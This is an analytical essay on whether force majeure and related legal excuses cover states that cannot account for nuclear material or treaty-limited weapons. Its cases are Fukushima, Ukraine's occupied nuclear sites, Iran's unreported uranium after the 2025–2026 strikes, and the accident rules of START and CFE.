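| Units 5 and 6 and two storage buildings | 10,029 | Inspectors had verified all of it again within four years |
| Storage pools of Units 3 and 4 | 2,101 | Workers had moved it out, and inspectors had verified it |
| Storage pools of Units 1 and 2 | 1,007 | Awaiting removal |
| Melted cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 | 1,496 | Still in the reactors, unmeasured |

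Even the unmelted fuel took years to verify. TEPCO had to build new covers and cranes before workers could lift it out of the damaged buildings. Rubble and deposits on some assemblies from Unit 3 hid the faint glow by which inspectors normally recognise spent fuel, so the IAEA measured the assemblies' radiation instead. Deposits also covered the serial numbers of some unused assemblies. Inspectors could not identify these individually, but they used a modified detector to confirm that they contained uranium-235. TEPCO later developed a way to clean the numbers.

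The melted cores are a different problem because they no longer consist of assemblies that anyone can count. Japan knew how much fuel had been in each reactor, but it could not determine what the debris contained or where it had settled. AFP's *UN watchdog chief visits Fukushima as Japan returns to nuclear power* reports around 880 tonnes of debris, of which a robotic claw had retrieved one tiny sample by early 2025.

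Since the IAEA could not measure this material, it tried to confirm that nobody was removing it. It put cameras and radiation detectors on a hillside facing the damaged units to detect anyone lifting an unshielded assembly out of the storage pools. It also placed cameras on each new route out of the reactors. TEPCO gives inspectors advance notice of its work, along with radiation surveys and video from its robots. Japan's additional protocol, a supplement to its safeguards agreement, allows short-notice visits but prohibits making them systematic. Japan therefore invited the IAEA to make routine short-notice visits under a separate article.

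These measures cannot show how much uranium and plutonium the debris contains, but they address the IAEA's main concern, which is diversion. Murray and colleagues work for the IAEA, Japan's nuclear regulator and TEPCO, so they had reason to describe the cooperation favourably, but their figures include the fuel that nobody had yet verified.

Nobody has written off the cores. Japan intends to retrieve them, so "accidental loss" would be the wrong entry. Murray and colleagues describe the debris as a new type of material, not quite spent fuel and not quite waste. The anomaly at Unit 3 will stay open until workers have recovered its core and inspectors have verified it, although its storage pool is already empty. In 2021 the IAEA, the regulator and TEPCO were still working out how to account for the nuclear content of the retrieved debris.

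### Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhia

Ukraine had lost control of some nuclear material before Russia's full-scale invasion. In April 2022 the IAEA said it had been unable in recent years to verify material that Ukraine had reported as no longer under its control. It did not say where this material was, but since 2014 Russia had occupied Crimea and there had been fighting in eastern Ukraine.

Russian troops reached the Chornobyl site on 24 February 2022. The next day, according to the IAEA (2025), Ukraine said in a special report that it had "lost control over nuclear material" there. It sent another report on 4 March, the day it told the IAEA that Russian forces had taken the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. A third, on 5 July, covered three smaller locations in the south-east.

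Ukraine's first special report reached the IAEA before data from the monitoring systems at Chornobyl stopped on 27 February. Russian forces left on 31 March, and on 26 and 27 April inspectors verified the material and restored continuity of knowledge. Technicians installed a satellite link, and the IAEA later announced that it was again receiving full data from every monitored site in Ukraine.

The IAEA recorded that throughout these weeks the Ukrainian authorities and plant operators continued to provide the reports and declarations that their agreements required. They also told the IAEA which operations they had postponed, such as moving spent fuel into dry storage, so that it could adjust its inspection plan.

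Zaporizhzhia has been harder because the occupation has not ended. Monitoring data from the plant stopped on 30 May 2022. When the connection returned in June, the IAEA downloaded the images its cameras had stored during the gap to check that it had not lost continuity of knowledge. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, stressed that inspectors still had to visit. According to Nuclear Engineering International, one reason was that two reactors had recently been refuelled, and inspectors had to verify the fuel before the reactors could restart. An IAEA team reached the plant on 1 September 2022, and the agency has kept staff there since.

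IAEA inspectors may now know more about the material at Zaporizhzhia than Ukraine, which has to declare it. The IAEA reported that, as of February 2023, Ukraine's nuclear regulator had not inspected the plant since 4 March 2022. Official communication between the plant and the regulator had still not resumed in September 2025. The IAEA, by contrast, had staff on site and was receiving all the data from its cameras, seals and monitors in Ukraine. It had found nothing to suggest a proliferation concern.

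A year later Russia still controlled the plant. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026) reported 26 total losses of outside power since the invasion began, ten of them in the latest reporting period. From 20 August to 7 September 2026 the plant relied on emergency diesel generators. These power losses mainly endanger the reactors, but they could also interrupt the IAEA's record of the nuclear material, since a loss of power stopped the cameras at Fukushima.

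### Would force majeure have covered Japan?

Japan could have pleaded an irresistible force even though earthquakes and tsunamis are arguably foreseeable there, since no government can stop a tsunami.

Japan's own conduct would be the harder issue. If poor flood defences or weak backup power had turned a natural disaster into a meltdown, another state could argue that neglect caused the impossibility. A state is not generally responsible for a private company's conduct, so TEPCO's failings would not automatically count as Japan's, but a failure by the government's nuclear regulator would.

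A tribunal would also have to distinguish danger from impossibility. The melted cores most clearly met the test of impossibility, because nobody had a method of measuring them. The storage pools of the damaged units probably met it too while there was no working equipment to remove the fuel. Distress would apply to staff who turned back because of lethal radiation, as it would have applied at the Muthanna bunkers.

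The excuse would have covered less material as access improved. At Units 5 and 6 and the storage buildings, it would have lasted only until the cranes and fuel-handling machines worked again. Japan could not have used the melted cores, about a tenth of the fuel on the site, to justify leaving the rest uncounted.

### Loss of territory as force majeure

The International Law Commission's examples of force majeure include the loss of territory to an insurrection and the devastation of an area by a foreign army. Ukraine's case has elements of both, because it lost control, as in an insurrection, but to a foreign army, and most of the material was still intact at its sites. These are only examples, and it would be strange to excuse a state that loses a reactor to rebels but not one that loses it to an invader.

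The other conditions also favour Ukraine. Russia might have argued that an invasion was foreseeable after 2014, much as the *Autopista* tribunal held that unrest in Venezuela was foreseeable. Ukraine could have answered that it faced an irresistible force, since it fought the invasion and could not keep the Russian army out of Chornobyl or Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine had not caused the occupation, and Russia would have had weak grounds to complain about an obstacle it had created.

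A government that armed the rebels who now hold its depot would have a much weaker plea. If it can still give them orders, the situation is not beyond its control. Other states would want evidence of who commands the site, as well as proof that the government no longer openly controls it.

After Ukraine lost control of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the Ukrainian staff went on operating the reactors under Russian command, and in April 2022 some communication by mobile phone and email was still possible. While those channels worked, Ukraine could probably still get figures from the plant. A state in that position should report what its staff can tell it and warn that it cannot check the information.

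The length of an occupation matters less than whether the impossibility continues. France lost its excuse in the *Rainbow Warrior* case once Major Mafart could travel, but after four years Ukraine still cannot send its regulator to Zaporizhzhia. At Chornobyl, Ukraine's full duties resumed once Russian forces had left and staff could work there safely. The site and the land around it were heavily mined, so the four weeks before inspectors verified the material look reasonable.

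### Why neither state needed a formal plea

Neither Murray and colleagues nor the IAEA's reports on Ukraine mention a plea of force majeure. But Ukraine's special reports supplied most of the facts needed for one, as did Iraq's 2014 letter about Muthanna. Either government might have used the term in unpublished correspondence, but there are good reasons it would not have needed to.

The IAEA accused neither Japan nor Ukraine of a breach, so neither needed an excuse. According to a later IAEA account, its Board expressed "grave concern" on 3 March 2022 that Russia's aggression was preventing the agency from fully and safely verifying nuclear material in Ukraine. The Board thus blamed Russia for the gap in verification less than a week after the data from Chornobyl stopped.

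The safeguards agreements also left little for Article 23 to excuse, because a state that reports a loss promptly, arranges for limited access and corrects its figures later is complying with its agreement. The definition of a physical inventory allows "derived estimates" as well as measurements, so a state that cannot measure its material may be able to comply by estimating it. Article 23 would matter mainly for duties without such flexibility, or for a state so badly hit that it could not send a special report.

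Pleading force majeure would not have solved the practical problem either. Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement, the Board can act when it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted material. The state need not be at fault, so even if a plea excused a breach, the material would still be unverified and the Board could still act. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance. Japan provided it through video, radiation surveys and extra visits.

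## Iran since June 2025: the missing report on bombed nuclear sites

Japan and Ukraine told the IAEA which nuclear material they could not count. Iran, however, had still not reported by November 2026 what happened to the uranium in its nuclear plants, 17 months after Israel and the United States bombed them. Iran's case is also harder to judge because it kept control of the sites and fears that its attackers will use whatever it discloses.

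### From the first attacks to the Cairo agreement

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because it had not cooperated fully since 2019 over undeclared nuclear material. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* Israel attacked Iran the next day.

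Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the IAEA on the first day of the attacks that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Rafael Grossi replied for the agency the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded facility. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025) records the exchange. The IAEA stopped inspecting, with Iran's agreement, when the attacks began. The United States bombed three facilities on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. By the end of the month, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

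Iran's parliament passed a law on 25 June suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July. Iran Daily's *Iranian Parliament moves to suspend cooperation with IAEA* (2025) describes its terms. The law barred inspectors from entering and officials from submitting reports until Iran was satisfied that its sovereignty, nuclear sites and scientists were secure and that other states respected its claimed right to enrich uranium. Anyone who broke it faced six months to two years in prison, a heavy fine, or 31 to 74 lashes. The Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, would decide when the conditions had been met.

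In August Iran proposed a new arrangement under which it would report on the damaged facilities within a month of the deal. Grossi answered that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and asked for special reports on the enriched uranium. He and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September. The IAEA's November report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), says that Iran agreed to report on the affected facilities and their material at the earliest possible time. The two sides' rights and obligations stayed the same. Neither side published the text, and they described it differently, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* noted.

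The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. UN sanctions returned in late September, and Iran said it would suspend the agreement, though it let inspectors visit several undamaged sites in October and November. On 20 November the Board adopted a resolution requiring Iran to comply "fully and without qualification". Iran told Grossi the same day that the agreement was terminated.

### The attacks of February 2026 and after

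The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes damage to entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant, to a heavy water plant, and to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA stopped inspections again and returned to Bushehr at the start of June.

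On 13 November 2026 the IAEA sent its member states a confidential report, which the Associated Press saw. Iran had told the agency that month that talks on inspections could not proceed while the US president was publicly threatening more attacks, but it also reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards once legal and actual conditions allowed. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting on 19 November.

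### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran held 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the first attacks began. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent associated with weapons. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60 per cent material, so Iran and the IAEA at least start from nearly the same figure.

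Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, along with one smaller location in Tehran. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), from February, divides them by whether the June 2025 attacks affected them. Combined with later accounts, it shows how access has shrunk:

| Facilities | Number | Inspected between the two rounds of attacks? | Inspected from March to mid-November 2026? |
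|---|---|---|---|
| Affected plants that held nuclear material, including Natanz and Fordow | 7 | No | No |
| Khondab reactor, hit while under construction | 1 | No | No |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | 1 | No | No |
| Units at Bushehr | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Other unaffected facilities | 9 | Yes, each at least once | No |
| Karun power plant, at an early stage of construction and without nuclear material | 1 | No | No |

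Iran declared the new Isfahan plant only on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains uranium.

### Iran's argument and the IAEA's reply

In an interview published in English as Iran Daily's *Iran's Nuclear Dossier Still Plagued by Politicization* (2025), Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, argued that the safeguards agreement presupposes normal conditions and that Article 68, on special reports, was meant for floods, earthquakes and fires. He said that a country at war could not establish its losses within 72 hours, which he gave as the deadline. He also said that no country would admit inspectors to a site that an enemy had just bombed, because the IAEA would pass what it learned to the Board, and the information would then reach the enemy.

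Kamalvandi also described a discussion from 1970, when states were negotiating the model for these agreements. By his account, Australia's representative asked whether the article covered war, and the IAEA's representative answered that officially it did not, but in practice there was no alternative to reading it that way. If this is accurate, it weakens Iran's case, because it suggests the IAEA already expected states to use the article in wartime. The article's wording covers "any unusual incident or circumstances", and Ukraine used it after Russia invaded.

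The agreement is also more flexible in wartime than Kamalvandi acknowledged. The model agreement it is based on lets a state and the IAEA arrange limits on access in unusual circumstances. Kamalvandi pointed to Articles 20 to 22 as a route to amendment, but Soldier of the Pen's blog post *Safeguards in wartime situation* notes that these provisions deal with consultation, referral to the Board and disputes. Iran can use them to raise the problem of wartime inspections, but they do not entitle it to stop reporting while it waits for an answer.

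The IAEA has conceded that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation", and offered to discuss how inspectors could take account of Iran's security concerns. But on 3 February 2026 Grossi wrote that Iran could not make its cooperation depend on the removal of perceived threats. Kamalvandi argued that by negotiating in Cairo the IAEA had accepted that the agreement was inadequate for such conditions. The negotiations don't show this, because two parties can agree on how to carry out a duty in difficult conditions without agreeing that the duty has lapsed.

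Grossi said Iran cannot suspend the agreement "under any circumstances." Iran could accept that and still plead force majeure for not reporting on one buried store of uranium, because such an excuse would leave the agreement in force.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that 19 members of the Board voted for the November 2025 resolution, which the United States, Britain, France and Germany had sponsored. China, Niger and Russia voted against it, and 12 members abstained. In a joint statement, Iran, Russia, China and five other states condemned the resolution as political, according to *IAEA passes resolution demanding access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites*. The votes show how much political support each side has, but they are weak evidence on the legal question because a state can abstain for many reasons.

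### Has Iran pleaded an excuse?

On 2 February 2026 Iran wrote to the IAEA that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that carrying them out would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". "Materially impracticable" resembles the material impossibility that force majeure requires, and "essential security considerations" resembles the essential interest that necessity protects.

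In the passages that the IAEA quoted, Iran did not mention Articles 23 to 25 or name any of the excuses, but it may have done so elsewhere. Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, referred the Board to a separate explanatory note for Iran's detailed objections to the IAEA's report in *Statement of H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi before adoption of the resolution*.

Legal commentary seems to have focused on the June 2025 attacks themselves. Opinio Juris' *The Erosion of Authority* (2025) calls their legality questionable, and SIPRI finds that they had no legal basis. Neither conclusion settles whether Iran may withhold its report. The answer may also differ between duties, since writing a letter is much easier than measuring uranium under rubble.

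### Filing a report

Force majeure might have excused a short delay in June 2025. Kamalvandi reasonably argued that a state under bombardment cannot survey its losses in three days. But a special report does not require a survey, so Iran could have listed the plants that had been hit, given the last recorded quantity of nuclear material at each, and said it did not know how much remained.

Iran was able to communicate with the IAEA during the attacks. It sent the agency a letter on the first day of the war, and in March 2026, during the second round of attacks, it told the agency about strikes on Natanz and Bushehr. Its offer in August 2025 to report within a month of a new arrangement damages the plea even more, because it implies that Iran expected to be able to produce the report and lacked only a deal it was willing to accept.

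For a few weeks Iran could have argued that the Cairo agreement gave it more time, since the agreement's phrase "the earliest possible time" is arguably looser than "without delay" in Article 68. The IAEA insisted in November 2025 that Article 68's wording still applied. Iran then terminated the Cairo agreement and lost any benefit from the looser wording.

Necessity fits Iran's argument better, because the danger can't be dismissed as speculation. Hungary could point only to possible damage from an unfinished dam, whereas Iran (2026), in a paper on the June 2026 draft resolution, counted at least 17 waves of attacks on its nuclear facilities between 13 June 2025 and 4 April 2026.

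A basic report would tell an attacker very little. The attackers know which plants they bombed, and the IAEA already has the quantities recorded before the war. If Iran has moved uranium to a place its enemies have not found, it could file a report and state that it is withholding the location. This would still be a breach, but a much smaller one than sending nothing for 17 months. Iran would find it very hard to show that complete silence was the only way to protect itself.

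Distress does not excuse the missing report. Iran has good reason to fear for its nuclear scientists, but a report on uranium need not name them or reveal where they work.

### Stating an accurate quantity

Iran's best argument for force majeure concerns the figure. Iran held its uranium enriched up to 60 per cent as uranium hexafluoride, which plants store in cylinders. The bombs may have burst some cylinders, buried others and left the rest intact. According to the Arms Control Association, Araghchi said in September 2025 that Iran was still assessing whether the material was accessible. If part of it was inaccessible, Iran could not measure that part, just as Japan could not measure the melted cores at Fukushima.

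Under the safeguards agreement, Iran could probably comply by reporting 440.9 kilograms as the last known quantity and correcting the figure later. It would need to plead force majeure only if the IAEA demanded a measured figure that nobody could produce.

The "special measures" of June 2025 weaken the plea. If Iranian staff moved cylinders to safety, someone knows how many and where they went. Iran could then count that material and would be withholding the figure by choice. Iran has not said what happened to the stock, so the IAEA cannot tell how much of it, if any, is inaccessible.

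In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle movements around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent. Satellite images show that people could get close to the entrance, but not whether they were repairing it, guarding it or taking uranium away. To plead force majeure, Iran would need to explain why nobody could go in and count the uranium.

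Iran could also argue that disclosing the figure is dangerous, because reporting that all 440.9 kilograms had survived and that its staff could retrieve them might give the United States and Israel a reason to bomb again. This is a stronger argument for necessity than a general appeal to security. It is weakened, however, by the fact that the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, even though Iran had disclosed nothing about the stock.

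Other states' interests also weigh heavily against a plea of necessity. The IAEA aims to detect within one month if a state has diverted enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Grossi's estimate implies the missing stock could be ten times that amount. A neighbour might reasonably accept a temporary gap in Iran's account of where the uranium is, but it has a much stronger claim to know whether the uranium still exists.

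Distress could justify a delay while staff searched contaminated or unstable buildings. It would not justify withholding the result once they had finished, or refusing to report on uranium they could count safely.

### Admitting inspectors to the bombed sites

"Impracticable" is a weaker word than "impossible", and the difference matters most at the bombed sites. Inspectors could not get access during the fighting in June 2025, and the IAEA agreed to stop inspecting, so Iran needed no excuse for those days. The four Western states told the Board in November 2026 that, according to Grossi, "no current technical reason" kept inspectors out. They are not neutral, since one of them had bombed the sites, but Iran's own letter of 2 February partly supports them. It said that the elimination of threats would create the conditions for further cooperation, but ending threats would not remove physical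 obstacles such as rubble in a tunnel. Iran was therefore objecting mainly to the risk of inspection and only partly, if at all, to any physical obstacle.

JURIST's *Iran to cooperate with UN nuclear watchdog despite security concerns* reported that Araghchi warned in July 2025 of security and safety risks in entering the bombed sites. Distress could excuse an official who kept people out of a building that might contain unexploded bombs or leaking chemicals, at least until specialists had checked it, but the official would have to decide building by building. Japan supported its restrictions at Fukushima with radiation surveys, and Iran could provide similar evidence without first letting anyone in.

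Necessity gives Iran a stronger argument. An inspector who entered the underground enrichment plant at Fordow could learn how far the bombs had penetrated and which machines had survived. The United States sits on the Board that receives the IAEA's findings and could use them to plan another strike.

Iran has some grounds to doubt that the IAEA would keep such information secret. After an inspection at Fordow in May 2025, inspectors took pages to Vienna that partly described the plant's interior. The IAEA called this an oversight, returned the pages 12 days after the inspection, and said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. In November 2026 Iran complained to the agency about an American offer of up to 20 million dollars for information on its nuclear programme. A reward of that size could tempt anyone with access to an inspection report.

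Even so, Iran would have to show that no lawful arrangement could protect the information. The blog post on wartime safeguards recommends special measures to keep inspection results and the location of nuclear material confidential. In November 2026 the IAEA encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return. According to The Media Line's *Iran says IAEA safeguards not built for wartime after strikes*, Iran has itself sought binding assurances against the misuse of data, which suggests that it thought they could help. If the IAEA refused to give any, the plea would be much stronger. But Iran had agreed in Cairo to a procedure for dealing with the bombed sites, and it abandoned that procedure on the day the Board criticised Iran.

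The plea is particularly weak for the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, about which the IAEA is "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says the plant came under attack in June 2025. If so, the attackers probably know where it is, and Iran is keeping the location mainly from the inspectors rather than from its enemies. The IAEA also offered to examine the plant's design information in Tehran, which would not require a site visit.

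### Admitting inspectors to undamaged sites

Iran has largely conceded that it could admit inspectors to its undamaged sites. Kamalvandi said that these sites raised no problem, because an enemy could not misuse the information. In September 2025 the IAEA gave notice of 11 inspections at sites in Tehran and Isfahan, and Iran initially allowed only one. By late February 2026, however, inspectors had visited every unaffected facility at least once, except the Karun construction site.

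The renewed attacks gave Iran a new reason to keep inspectors away, and it was a good one while the fighting lasted. But inspectors returned to Bushehr in June and September 2026, although Iran had reported several attacks on that site in the spring. If they could work safely there, Iran would need to explain why they could not visit a research reactor in Tehran, and the continuing threat of attack does not explain it because Bushehr faces the same threat.

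Necessity is also unconvincing, because inspecting an undamaged laboratory does not reveal how well an enemy's bombs worked, and Iran declared the locations of these facilities long ago. Distress would apply only while an attack or other immediate danger threatened the people on the site.

### Iran's own law and the treaty exits

Iran may have been referring to its suspension law when it used the phrase "legally untenable". Soon after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that it could prevent the IAEA from verifying Iran's compliance, depending on how Iran applied it. But Iran's own legislation does not excuse a breach of a treaty.

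Cooperation remained possible even under the Iranian law, because the Supreme National Security Council could approve inspections and did so. An official who sent the IAEA a report without approval risked prison or flogging, but the Iranian state created that risk and could remove it.

Iran International reports that Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman for parliament's national security committee, offered a different justification, based on Article 10 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The NPT requires Iran to have a safeguards agreement, but Article 10 lets a state withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The suspension bill, which RFE/RL (2025) quoted, used the same phrase. However, Pezeshkian said in September 2025 that Iran would not leave the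 NPT, and a state cannot easily claim the benefits of withdrawal while it remains a party.

Article 60 allows a party to suspend a treaty in response to a material breach by another party. The safeguards agreement is between Iran and the IAEA, which did not carry out the attacks, so Iran would have to show that the agency itself had materially breached the agreement. Iran complains that Grossi never condemned the attacks, but it would need to identify a term of the agreement that required him to do so.

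### The unlawful attacks and countermeasures

Iran's moral argument is easier to understand than its legal one. According to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Najafi said at the Board's November 2026 meeting that holding Iran responsible for the disruption of monitoring would blame the victim instead of the aggressor. The Iranian diplomat Gharibabadi similarly said in June, in a post that Dawn quoted, that the IAEA could not overlook who had carried out the attacks and then expect Iran to bear the technical and political costs.

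If the attacks were unlawful, the United States is badly placed to complain of an impossibility it helped to create, and Iran could demand reparation from the attackers, perhaps including the cost of finding and measuring the uranium again. Iran's earlier non-compliance should not automatically defeat its pleas, because failing to answer inspectors' questions does not entitle another state to bomb the sites.

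The IAEA and most members of its Board took no part in the attacks and are still entitled to Iran's reports. The illegality of an attack does not by itself prevent the attacked state from reporting the damage, as Ukraine's special reports show.

Iran could try to describe its refusal to report as a countermeasure, a breach that a state commits to pressure another state into stopping or repairing its own wrongful act. A countermeasure is deliberate, so Iran would not have to show that it was unable to report. The suspension law somewhat resembles a countermeasure because it made renewed cooperation depend on respect for Iran's sovereignty and the security of its nuclear sites.

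The plea would face a difficulty because the refusal harms parties other than the United States. Under Article 49 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong, by withholding what it owes that state. Iran owes its reports to the IAEA. Withholding them might put pressure on Washington, but it directly denies the agency what it is owed under the agreement and leaves every other party to the NPT without the assurance that inspections provide.

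Self-defence has a similar limit. The International Law Commission accepted that a state defending itself may sometimes breach duties other than the ban on force. That might help Iran justify hiding uranium from an attacker, but the Commission left open how far self-defence can excuse such a breach towards states that took no part in the attack.

Countermeasures must also be proportionate and, as far as possible, allow the state to resume its obligations later. Iran could send the missing report at any time, but that would not restore the IAEA's continuity of knowledge. Inspectors would have to work out again how much uranium Iran has, and would find it harder to tell uranium destroyed by the bombs from uranium removed during the months without inspections.

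## The CFE and START treaties: written rules for equipment lost in accidents and war

Much of the dispute between Iran and the IAEA concerns what a duty to report means after an attack. Negotiators can settle some of this question in advance by agreeing on rules for what a state must do when it loses something it has declared. Three arms control treaties contain such rules. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited long-range nuclear missiles, their launchers and heavy bombers. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011.

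### Lost and disabled nuclear weapons

Under START I, each side had to notify the other within five days of any change in its declared weapons. The *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty* required a notice of accidental loss to give the approximate or assumed location, the assumed date, and the circumstances "if such circumstances are known". If a bomber disappeared over the Arctic Ocean, its owner could comply by giving a likely position and date and saying the cause was unknown. As with a special report to the IAEA, the owner had to send the notice even if it was incomplete.

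The state that owned a weapon decided whether it had been lost. The weapon stopped being counted on the date given in the notice, even if that date was a guess. The owner did not have to produce wreckage.

The rules were stricter for a weapon disabled beyond repair. Its owner again judged its condition, but then had to destroy it by the treaty's ordinary procedures, which included inspection. For a bomber wrecked on a runway, crews would have had to cut off the tail, separate the wings and cut the rest of the fuselage in two.

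The two sides had reason to insist on this. According to the *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*, Soviet crews had destroyed SS-23 missile launchers under an earlier treaty and then welded sections back onto some of the vehicles. START I therefore prohibited reattaching pieces cut from a launcher's chassis. If crews could partly rebuild a launcher after its official destruction, a statement that one was beyond repair would not have been enough to reassure the other side.

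Under the lenient rule for lost weapons, a state could hide a missile and report it lost. START I reduced this risk by requiring each side to declare a unique identifier for each missile on a mobile launcher. If a "lost" missile turned up later, inspectors could match its identifier to the notice of loss.

START I also allowed a side to cancel a display of weapons because of force majeure. Each side could ask the other to display bombers or mobile launchers in the open, where satellites could see them. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* includes a standard message for cancelling a display "due to force majeure circumstances". Separate messages covered bombers that could not readily move because of maintenance or operations, and submarines not in port. Since these routine obstacles had their own messages, the negotiators presumably meant force majeure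 to cover something rarer.

New START simplified the rule. A weapon that was lost in an accident or disabled beyond repair counted as eliminated, and its owner again had five days to notify the change. A weapon qualified if repair or recovery would be too expensive to be practical, which is a much easier test to meet than material impossibility. The easier test did little harm, since it only removed useless weapons from the count.

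Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 shows how the rule would have worked in wartime. Russia had by then suspended its participation in New START, but the drones hit bombers of a type that the treaty limited. An enemy attack can disable a bomber beyond repair just as an accident can. Had the treaty been operating normally, Russia would have had until 6 June to report any bombers it considered beyond repair. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that the aircraft were damaged, not destroyed, and that Russia would restore them. If so, they would have stayed in the count. A state that wrongly keeps wrecked bombers in its count mainly harms itself, because each one uses up part of its permitted total.

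### The CFE limit on accidents

The CFE treaty gave states 40 months to destroy or convert whatever they held above their limits. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* describes the approved methods in detail. Crews who cut up a tank, for example, had to sever its gun within 100 millimetres of the breech. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the protocol, equipment that a state had reduced by these procedures no longer counted against the treaty's limits.

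A state could also count equipment destroyed by accident towards the amount it had to eliminate, on four conditions:

- The credit could not exceed 1.5 per cent of the maximum holding that the state had notified for that category when it signed the treaty.
- The state had to notify all the other parties within seven days, giving the type of equipment, the date, the approximate location and the circumstances.
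- It had to send documentary evidence, such as an investigation report, within 90 days of the notice.
- If anything about the accident remained ambiguous, the reduction was incomplete until the parties had resolved the matter.

Suppose a state may keep 4,000 tanks but has 5,000, so it must eliminate 1,000. An explosion at a depot then destroys 75. The state can count only 60 of them towards the 1,000, because the limit is 1.5 per cent of the 4,000 it may keep. It must still eliminate 940 by other approved methods, although it has only 925 surplus tanks left. It could eliminate 15 tanks that it was entitled to keep and replace them later. It might instead take 15 of the wrecks to an official reduction site, provided that each still had its hull, turret and main gun as a complete assembly.

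The cap limited what a state could gain by lying. If it hid 60 tanks and claimed an explosion had destroyed them, it would have 4,060 tanks instead of 4,000, which would probably not change the military balance. The protocol placed similar limits on other methods that were easy to abuse, such as using old tanks as targets or displaying them in museums.

| Rule | START I | New START | CFE |
|---|---|---|---|
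| Deadline for notice | 5 days | 5 days | 7 days |
| Uncertainty allowed | Assumed date and location, unknown circumstances | Repair may be possible but impractically expensive | Approximate location |
| Further proof | Inspectable destruction of disabled weapons | None in the rule itself | Documents within 90 days |
| Cap | None | None | 1.5 per cent per category |

### Tanks in separatist hands

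The accident rules do not cover weapons that survive but fall into other hands. This problem arose under the CFE treaty soon after the Soviet Union broke up. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons threats, the parties signed an agreement in Tashkent on 15 May 1992 that divided the Soviet equipment and limits among the successor states. Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan thereby took on duties for territory they did not fully control.

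The Jamestown Foundation's *Gudauta Base and Unaccounted-for Treaty-Limited Equipment* links the problem to the separatist conflicts in Transnistria (Moldova), Abkhazia and South Ossetia (Georgia), and Nagorno-Karabakh (Azerbaijan). Diplomats called the weapons "unaccounted for and uncontrolled", but a weapon can be one without the other. A government that has lost control of a tank can still account for it by reporting its type and where it was last seen, while a state that secretly supplies a tank to separatists may still control it without accounting for it.

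Inspectors could not establish how many such weapons there were, because they depended on governments for access, and these governments could not take them into the areas concerned. The parties knew much more about the former Soviet equipment stored east of the Ural mountains. SIPRI records that Moscow pledged in June 1991 to destroy or convert 14,500 items there. In 1996, when Russia was having trouble meeting the figure for tanks, the other parties let it substitute armoured combat vehicles for some of them and make up the shortfall later. They could negotiate these changes because they knew the number of items and which state was responsible for them. Russia and Kazakhstan finished destroying the remaining excess in mid-2003.

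Responsibility for the separatists' weapons was disputed. The governments that had lost territory could say that they had no access to the weapons. The Jamestown Foundation counted the equipment among Russia's breaches of its commitments. The problems that the United States listed around Nagorno-Karabakh included an apparent failure to report equipment received from Russia and troops reportedly stationed in Azerbaijan without its consent. In 2010 the United States was unsure whether these problems could be resolved without a political settlement of the conflict.

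The other parties mostly treated the uncontrolled weapons as a shared political problem. The United States and Azerbaijan issued a joint statement of concern, and SIPRI notes that the treaty's second review conference, in 2001, especially emphasized the issue. NATO members also supported Georgia in a related dispute over the Russian base at Gudauta, in an area that Abkhaz forces controlled.

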